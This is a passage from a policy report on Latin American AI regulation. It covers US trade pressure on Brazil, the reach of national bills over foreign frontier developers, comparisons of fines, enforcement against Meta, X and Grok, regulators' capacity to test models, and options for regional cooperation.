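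The strongest US pressure on a Latin American country's digital rules has come through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to foreign practices that it finds harmful to US commerce and either unreasonable or discriminatory. On 9 July 2025, President Trump threatened Brazil with 50% tariffs, according to Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043*. Six days later, the USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil.

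The investigation covered digital trade and payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and deforestation. On 1 June 2026 the USTR found Brazil's practices in all six areas actionable. On 15 July it announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods and accused Brazil of punishing US technology companies that refused to censor political speech (USTR, 2026).

Brazil's AI bill was not a basis for the USTR's digital findings. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) identifies only two grounds: confidential court orders to social media companies, and alleged favouritism towards Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. The USTR expressly declined to make findings on restrictions on sending personal data abroad or on a June 2025 Brazilian Supreme Court decision. Brazil had an interest in making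 the findings look narrow, but it cites the US notice page by page, so its description is easy to check.

The AI bill could still become a target. On 1 July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the USTR in *Brazil Section 301 USTR Approved* (2026) to use its talks with Brazil to address proposed AI legislation and other rules, though it described these as "beyond the scope of this investigation". It also opposed broad tariffs, which it thought would hurt US manufacturers and consumers. The letter is clear evidence of lobbying, but there is no sign that Brazil has changed its AI bill in response.

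Brazil's defence of its court orders would also work for a frontier-model law. Brazil argued that its rules apply to domestic and foreign companies alike, and that a rule isn't discriminatory just because the most visible companies are American. Such a law would mostly affect US and Chinese companies, since they make most frontier models. If Brazil copied California's thresholds, US negotiators would find it awkward to call them unfair to American business.

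### American lobbies want different things

US industry is divided over how Brazil should handle copyright in AI. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, told the US Trade Representative in its *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) that Brazil's plans would severely limit AI training or impose impractical licensing requirements. It wants Washington to treat such rules as trade barriers. But IIPA (2026), a coalition of US copyright industries, wants Brazil's AI bills to meet the intellectual property standards of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

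In its 2026 report on intellectual property, the US Trade Representative (USTR) supports AI laws that ensure respect for copyright, along with voluntary licensing, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* (2026). The US government therefore does not side entirely with the technology companies, and Brazilian legislators who want authors to be paid can find some support in Washington, although a compulsory payment scheme might go further than the USTR would like.

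Competition law has drawn much more direct criticism. The Rio Times (2026) reports that the USTR devoted eight pages of its annual report on trade barriers, published on 31 March, to Brazil, and criticized Pix, the digital-markets bill, import taxes and social media rules. In July, members of the US Congress objected in writing to the digital-markets bill and compared it to the EU's Digital Markets Act (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations*, 2026). Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed the bill anyway on 3 December.

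Fear of tariffs may have made deputies more cautious about the AI bill, but this is conjecture. The best-documented case of lobbying changing an AI bill in the region is the removal of worker protections, won by the CNI, which represents Brazilian industry. MundoCoop reports that senators also dropped social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. US platforms had an obvious interest in that change, but Brazilian politicians worried about free speech wanted it too.

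### What trade agreements promise

Trade agreements may limit AI laws less visibly than tariffs do. In October 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council complained that Argentina did not recognise US data protection as adequate, which made it harder for companies to send personal data to the United States. Two weeks later, the two countries announced in a joint statement the framework for a trade agreement under which Argentina would recognise the United States as an adequate destination for data and would not discriminate against US digital services. The council had asked for the data recognition, but so had others, so its influence is uncertain.

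Neither promise would prevent Argentina from requiring all frontier developers to publish safety tests. A US company might call such a law discriminatory if it exempted Argentine developers, or if legislators chose a threshold to catch one American competitor. The joint statement does not appear to mention AI safety laws, and President Milei doesn't want them anyway, so it is hard to attribute their absence to the agreement.

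Mexico has had a more specific obligation since 2020. Its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA, generally forbids governments from demanding a program's source code or algorithms as a condition of sale, though regulators may still demand them for a particular investigation. A Mexican law modeled on California's would comply because it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, not source code. A law that required every developer to hand over its model's code before release would be much harder to defend.

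US influence can also work by example. Chile's government looked to the United States and Singapore for its new approach, and there is no evidence that Washington demanded the change. Domestic opposition has limited that approach in at least one area, copyright. The Brazilian Report's *Kast fails to sneak AI copyright exemptions in multi-purpose bill* describes strong resistance from non-governmental groups to looser rules for AI.

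### Who uses Europe's delays as an argument?

Critics of the European model began citing its difficulties before the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules in July 2026. In November 2025, Fernández de Córdova and colleagues pointed to the EU's plan for "administrative simplification" and Japan's more flexible law as evidence that countries could choose among several approaches. In December, Amunátegui and colleagues called a long postponement of the EU Act practically useless. They saw it as evidence of weaknesses in the Act's design and a reason for Chile to choose a different approach.

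Otero-Iglesias and Rodríguez, who support strong rules, argue in *From Brussels to Brasilia* that Europe's retreat under pressure from Washington and Silicon Valley leaves countries that followed it afraid of facing the technology companies alone. That fear is reasonable for Brazil, which has already faced tariffs over a digital dispute. Such fear could lead legislators to weaken their bills or to seek allies in the region.

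No published record appears to exist of a Latin American legislator citing the 2026 delay in a debate on an AI bill. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, criticised the bill's European origins weeks after the Omnibus took effect, but according to press accounts she objected to the focus on risks and prohibitions. So far, the argument from delay has come mainly from academics and consultants.

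The argument also applies to only half of the EU Act. The Omnibus delayed the rules that Latin American legislators copied most, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Europe has started to enforce the rules for those models, which most of the legislators left out.

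## Could Latin American authorities enforce such rules against foreign developers?

Brazil could probably enforce basic safety duties against a large American developer, because it is a big market and has already made Meta and X comply with its orders. A small country acting alone would find this much harder, and no country can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The fines in the Brazilian and Chilean bills are too small to deter a frontier developer, so enforcement would depend mainly on the power to cut off a developer's access to customers.

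### How the texts reach a company abroad

The leading frontier developers are in the United States and China. A Latin American law can cover them if they offer a product in the country, if people there use their systems' output, or if they have an office or legal representative there. A representative gives the regulator someone to notify, question and fine. Without one, the regulator may have to send legal documents through diplomatic channels, and US courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

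Chile's 2024 bill, as the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia filed it, covers foreign providers and deployers whenever people use their systems' output in Chile. It also defines an "authorised representative", a person or company domiciled in Chile that has agreed in writing to carry out a foreign provider's duties. Unlike EU law, however, it doesn't appear to require the provider to appoint one, so it could apply to a developer that has nobody in Chile to respond to the authorities.

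The version now in Chile's Senate may be narrower. CNN Chile reported in November 2026 that it would apply to operators "nacionales o extranjeros domiciliados en Chile" (Chilean, or foreign and domiciled in Chile). If so, the law would cover a Chilean clinic using a model but not a company selling that model from California. However, the phrase conflicts with the 2024 text and may be a journalist's shortening of a longer article in the bill.

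Argentine deputies have proposed several versions of such rules. A bill published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2024) covers anyone responsible for AI that is developed, sold or used in Argentina or has "algún efecto" (any effect) there. Another bill in the records of the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación repeats this clause and would require everyone who develops or operates AI systems to join a national register. Read literally, the second bill would require a Korean studio to register if it used AI to draw the background of a film shown in Buenos Aires, and no regulator could enforce that consistently.

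A bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2023) applies to people who develop or use AI in Argentina, wherever the servers are, so an Argentine company could not avoid the law by renting computers abroad. The bill may not cover a foreign developer, however. A later bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2025) applies only to people and companies that "act" in Argentine territory, and it leaves open whether selling online counts as acting there.

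| Text | How it could reach a foreign developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate text of December 2024 | Defines developers without regard to nationality | No AI-specific duty to appoint a representative known |
| Chile, bill of May 2024 | People use the system's output in Chile | Representative defined but apparently optional |
| Chile, Senate version as reported in November 2026 | Domicile in Chile | May exclude companies that sell from abroad |
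| Peru, regulation of 2025 | No specific clause on foreign companies known | The regulator cannot fine anyone |
| El Salvador, ANIA rules of 2025 | Developers that market a system or model under their own name | ANIA can request information only from organisations covered by its registration article |
| Mexico, Senate draft of April 2026 | None reported | Not law |
| Colombia, Senate bill 43 of 2025 | Anyone involved at any stage of a system's life cycle | Appears to have lapsed in 2026 |

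The Colombian clause, published in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025), covers developers and deployers, whether they are public bodies or companies. It could have helped a regulator trace a fault from a hospital back to the company that trained the model, but it would not have compelled that company to answer.

Brazil can partly fill its gap with other laws. In June 2025 its Supreme Court held that internet platforms operating in Brazil must keep a representative there, and a 2025 law on children's online safety imposes a similar duty on foreign companies whose products children are likely to use. Many chatbots would fall under at least one of these rules. A company that only sells API access to businesses could more plausibly argue that neither applies.

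Such rules would be hardest to enforce for open models. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the companies behind it claimed that European law didn't apply to them. The order affected the service, but anyone could still download the model's weights and run them. Similarly, a Latin American authority could act against a local company that hosted the model or built a product on it, but not against a criminal with a private copy.

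### How large are the fines?

Chile's bill sets its maximum fine in monthly tax units (UTM), an accounting unit that the government adjusts for inflation. On 28 October 2026, BioBioChile listed the UTM at 72,151 pesos and the dollar at about 985 pesos. The maximum of 20,000 UTM was therefore worth about $1.5 million:

20,000 × 72,151 = 1,443,020,000 pesos

1,443,020,000 ÷ 985 ≈ $1.46 million

Brazil's Senate text allows fines of up to 2% of a company's or group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction. At 5.7 reais to the dollar, roughly the rate in early December 2026, the cap is about $8.8 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

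Suppose a frontier developer earns $20 billion a year worldwide, including $400 million in Brazil and $60 million in Chile.

| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Fixed ceiling | $1.46 million | 38 minutes |
| Brazil | 2% × $400 million | $8 million | 3.5 hours |
| EU | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million | 11 days |

The Latin American fines look less trivial when compared with local revenue. Chile's is 2.4% of what the company earns in Chile, and Brazil's is 2% of what it earns in Brazil. A manager deciding whether to stay in either country might think the fines worth avoiding. But testing a model for dangerous abilities, or delaying its release, affects the company's whole business and could easily cost more than $8 million.

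Brazil's ceiling also protects the largest companies, because the maximum fine for one infraction stops rising once annual revenue in Brazil passes about $440 million. Several infractions could add up to more, and regulators could still suspend the system. Chile's fixed ceiling of $1.5 million is high enough to bankrupt many start-ups, though losing them as customers would have little effect on OpenAI. Chile's ceiling may disappear, because the government's amendment of 4 December would leave penalties to other laws, according to Olmos and Rivera.

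### Meta, X and Grok

On 2 July 2024, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI, and threatened a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. Meta could have paid that indefinitely, but it complied and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and exclude the data of people under 18 for the time being.

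The result was a compromise, as both sides had leverage. Meta wanted to keep training on the posts of one of its largest groups of users, which the ANPD could prevent, but Meta could withhold new features that Brazilians wanted. Meta could also hardly argue that a pause was impossible, because it had paused similar plans in Europe a few weeks earlier at the Irish regulator's request.

The case was unusually easy to investigate. Meta had announced its plans in a privacy policy, so the ANPD did not need to examine a model. Authorities would have no such public document to rely on if a company concealed a failed safety test.

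X resisted for longer. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over court orders to block accounts, then missed a deadline to name a legal representative. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block the platform on 30 August. The court also took money from the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X. The block ended on 8 October, after X named a representative, obeyed the orders and paid R$28.6 million in fines.

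The X case is the clearest evidence that Brazil can force a foreign company to comply. The fines were again small, at about $5 million, but X lost an audience of more than 20 million people, many of whom moved to its competitors. Seizing Starlink's money worked because Musk had another business in Brazil. Google or Microsoft would be similarly exposed, but DeepSeek would have much less to lose.

Brazil's block of X is also a poor model for routine enforcement. A Supreme Court justice ordered it, and a data protection agency that tried the same thing would face quicker legal challenges. The court had to threaten ordinary users with fines of R$50,000 a day for reaching X through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Blocking a frontier model would hurt more people who had done nothing wrong, because hospitals, banks and software companies might depend on its API. The United States also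 cited the orders to X as one of its grounds for tariffs.

In January 2026, users of X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and European and Californian authorities opened investigations. X announced restrictions on 14 January. On 20 January, Brazil's ANPD, federal prosecutors and consumer protection secretariat jointly told the company to stop such images. In February they judged its response insufficient, partly because their own technical teams could still produce the images, and ordered further measures.

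Brazil therefore acted against a frontier developer without having an AI law, by using its rules on data, consumers and children. It is hard to separate the effect of its orders from that of complaints by a dozen other governments. The simultaneous pressure probably helped, because Musk could not present the demands as one country's quarrel with him. The harm was also visible to anyone, and officials could check for it by typing a request, neither of which would be true of a model that gives good advice on making a virus.

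The Senate text would help only partly with Grok. It bans systems whose purpose is to enable child sexual abuse material, but has no equivalent ban for material depicting adults. In a technical note of March 2026, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, proposed adding systems meant to produce nude or sexual images of people without their consent, and noted that women are more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. Even with that addition, the ban would depend on a system's purpose, so xAI could answer that Grok is a general assistant. The addition would help more indirectly, because developers must take measures against banned uses. xAI would therefore have to try to prevent these images even if Grok itself remained legal.

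### Could a regulator judge a frontier model?

None of the region's likely supervisors was set up to test frontier models. Brazil's ANPD is the strongest. The government turned it into a full regulatory agency in September 2025 and created 200 specialist posts, but those specialists must also enforce data protection and the new law on children's online safety in a country of more than 210 million people. The UK's AI Security Institute, which works only on advanced AI, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

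Chile's data protection agency has barely begun work, since the law behind it was due to take full effect on 1 December 2026. June 2025 slides on the AI bill, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, describe a plan for the agency to coordinate with the national cybersecurity agency, which would be a sensible way to get hacking expertise. It is unclear whether the government's amendment would keep this arrangement.

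Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A regulator can test a commercial model through its API, with the developer's own computers doing the work. Suppose officials ask 2,000 questions and each uses 10,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the test costs:

2,000 × 10,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $400

Running an open model requires hardware. At one byte per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Authorities could use such a server at a large university or rent one from a cloud provider. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025, without needing the company's cooperation.

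Expertise costs much more, because someone has to write 2,000 good questions about virology or computer security and recognise a dangerous answer. Even expert testers are limited if they can only use the finished product. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, they learn that the safeguard worked this time, but not what the model knows or whether a cleverer request would get through. Specialised institutes therefore ask developers for versions with fewer safeguards, which developers mostly provide under voluntary agreements. A Latin American authority would need either such an agreement or a law that requires access.

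Evaluations done in other countries could save a Latin American authority much of the work of assessing models itself. The large American developers publish long reports on their new models. The fuller reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office are confidential. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such agreement with a Latin American AI authority is publicly known. California's law also keeps companies' reports on internal use of their models out of the public record.

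Brazil is the obvious candidate for an agreement with the EU, because the ANPD already deals with European data protection authorities. El Salvador's ANIA would find it harder to persuade the EU that it needs the documents, because it has promised not to demand them itself.

### Latam-GPT and the Brazilian developers

Rules written for companies like OpenAI could also burden the few companies and research groups that build models in Latin America. Latam-GPT, the project led by Chile, reportedly cost about $550,000 to develop, and the maximum Chilean fine is more than two and a half times that. In Brazil, the start-up Maritaca AI makes its Sabiá models by adapting existing models to work better in Portuguese.

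A compute threshold would leave such projects alone. Latam-GPT's developers planned a model with about 50 billion parameters and collected roughly eight terabytes of text, which is in the region of 2 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size once on all of it would take:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is above the threshold at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, but it is about one-seventeenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The number would be lower for developers who, like Maritaca, start from somebody else's open model.

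Brazil's Senate text offers less certainty because it has no threshold. CGI.br notes that the bill places few obligations on AI systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose, but Latam-GPT and Sabiá are each generative and general-purpose. The bill does provide for lighter treatment in several places. Article 67 calls for different criteria for small companies and start-ups that promote the national technology industry. Article 73 calls for simplified rules for public-interest projects and for research aimed at technological autonomy, a description that fits Latam-GPT quite well.

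Regulators would still have to write these regimes. CGI.br, like Gaya at the Chamber's hearings, wants to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory for every AI system. It argues that a risk-based law contradicts itself if companies don't have to assess the risks of their systems. The duty would not be new to general-purpose developers, and regulators could simplify it for small firms.

Concern about burdening local developers is therefore a good reason to oppose vague duties, but a weak reason to oppose rules for frontier models that apply only above a high compute threshold.

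### What should the region do?

Some argue that countries should regulate only the use of AI, because that is what they can supervise. For example, a clinic in Santiago has an address, a licence and patients who can complain, so its regulator can order it to stop using a model without tracing the developer in California. Amunátegui and colleagues add that Chile has fewer resources than the countries that lead in AI, and cite other Chilean specialists who want simple rules in the most important areas, limited to what authorities can oversee.

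This is good advice for hiring tools and medical software. If large hospitals and banks refused to buy models without safety documentation, that would also put some pressure on developers. But a single clinic lacks that bargaining power, and no sector's regulator supervises a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack. Regulating only uses would leave the most serious risks for the European Union and California to address.

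A government could instead accept compliance with EU or Californian rules as compliance with its own. Similarly, medicines regulators in the region often shorten their review of a drug that US or European authorities have approved, because repeating every clinical trial would waste money and delay treatment. The case for relying on foreign regulators is even stronger for frontier models, because a model is the same product everywhere, at least before local companies adapt it.

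No European or American authority approves frontier models before release, so the comparison fails on an important point. The AI Office may not have examined a model, and a company can comply with California's law while following its own lax framework. Recognition would then mean trusting the developer. It would also not address weaknesses that appear mainly in Guarani or Quechua. A more careful version would require the company to send the local regulator the same reports and incident notices it sends abroad, and would let the regulator ask questions.

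Brazil could go further and write its own frontier duties. Its market is large enough to support them, as the cases of Meta and X showed, and it would no longer depend on European politicians who might weaken their rules. Its regulator could also hear directly from the company about an incident that affected Brazilians. However, twenty countries might each write a different law, and developers might then delay new models in the smaller countries or not release them there. This is a realistic concern even for Brazil, where Meta withdrew its AI features in 2024. Using thresholds and definitions from California or the EU would make compliance easier, but a small country such as Costa Rica would still have little chance of changing a frontier developer's behaviour alone.

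A joint regional body would solve the problem of size. Latin America has more than 650 million people, and a single team could employ the virologists and security experts that no national agency can afford. A small precedent dates from May 2023, when data protection authorities in the Ibero-American network, which also includes Spain and Portugal, announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. The authorities can share findings through the network, but each must still use its own national powers.

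Giving a regional body power over companies would require a treaty, and Argentina's President Milei is unlikely to sign one that restricts AI developers. The Andean Community can already adopt decisions that apply directly in its four member countries, Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, but it doesn't include Brazil, Mexico or Argentina, the region's three largest AI markets. Governments also already have many forums for discussing AI governance. In July 2026, for example, Chile's science minister joined representatives of more than 100 countries at a UN forum in Geneva, T13 reported.

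A shared testing team would be easier to create than a shared regulator. Two or three governments could start one with a few million dollars, put it in a university and send its results to their own authorities. It could begin with open models, which anyone can test without permission, and with requests in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Developers could refuse to give it deeper access, and it could not punish them. Its findings would still give the ANPD better grounds for an order than a company's own report, and governments that disagree about regulation could use the same results.
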